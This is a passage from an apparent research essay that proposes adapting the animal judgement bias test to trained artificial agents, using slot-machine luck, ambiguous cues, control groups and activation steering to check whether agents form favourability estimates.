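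*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines a related question, whether such agents choose by posterior sampling. A posterior sampler picks one possible state of the world at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as though that state were real. In the two-world example, it would choose B over a guaranteed 0.45 75% of the time before A failed and 65% of the time afterwards. Detecting this difference reliably would take several hundred choices.

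### A judgement bias test for an artificial agent

Experimenters could adapt the judgement bias test that they use on animals, but a limited search found no published test of this kind on a trained artificial agent and no detailed proposal for one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes the closest match, a test of optimism. The test measures whether a language model rates its own prospects as better than those of an unspecified subject when estimating how likely a good or bad event is to happen to each. It involves no trained cues and no history of reward, so it can't show whether success or failure changes the model's estimates.

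In a fuller version, each training episode could begin with slot machines that pay well in a rich world and badly in a poor one. The agent would then receive a series of cues in the form of numbers, and decide each time whether to press a lever. Good cues would be scattered around 1 and bad cues around 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A press would gain 1 after a good cue and lose 1 after a bad one. If 70% of cues were good in the rich world and 30% in the poor one, an agent that was sure of its world should press whenever the cue was above

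0.5 − 0.25 × ln(odds of a good cue).

This threshold is 0.29 in the rich world and 0.71 in the poor one, so the agent should press at a cue of 0.5 after doing well on the slot machines, but not after doing badly. The scatter in the training cues is important because an agent trained only on cues of exactly 0 and 1 would find a cue of 0.5 unfamiliar, and its response might be arbitrary.

After training, the experimenters would fix the weights, vary how often the slot machines paid, and present cues between 0 and 1 without resetting the network's activity. Rats may learn that ambiguous tones never bring food, but experimenters could prevent this in an artificial agent by saving its activity before each ambiguous cue and restoring it afterwards. They could also give the same agent a good history and a bad one from the same starting point. They would still need to train several networks from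 different random starts, because thousands of choices by one network are evidence only about that network. A version with two levers, like the one Parker and colleagues used with rats, would help rule out a general change in how readily the agent acts as an explanation.

The experimenters should also train a second group of agents for which luck on the slot machines is unrelated to the cues. These agents should ignore their luck when responding to a cue. If they still became pessimistic after losses, the pessimism would be a side effect of losing rather than a learned estimate. Researchers can't run this control on animals, because they can't choose how closely different kinds of luck were correlated in the animals' ancestral environments.

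Even a shift in the first group could come from a specific rule connecting slot machines to cues. To test for a more general estimate, the experimenters could train agents on some episodes where slot machines come before cues and others where a maze comes before a choice between safe and risky doors. They could then test the agents on slot machines followed by doors, a combination absent from training. If bad luck on the machines made the agents more cautious about the doors, separate rules for each pairing would be a poor explanation. The experimenters could then look for the pattern of activity that distinguishes rich worlds from poor ones and shift an agent towards the poor pattern during a run of good luck. If that pattern is a favourability estimate, the agent's threshold for pressing the lever should move from 0.29 towards 0.71, and it should choose the safe door more often. Equally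 large shifts in random directions should have much less effect.
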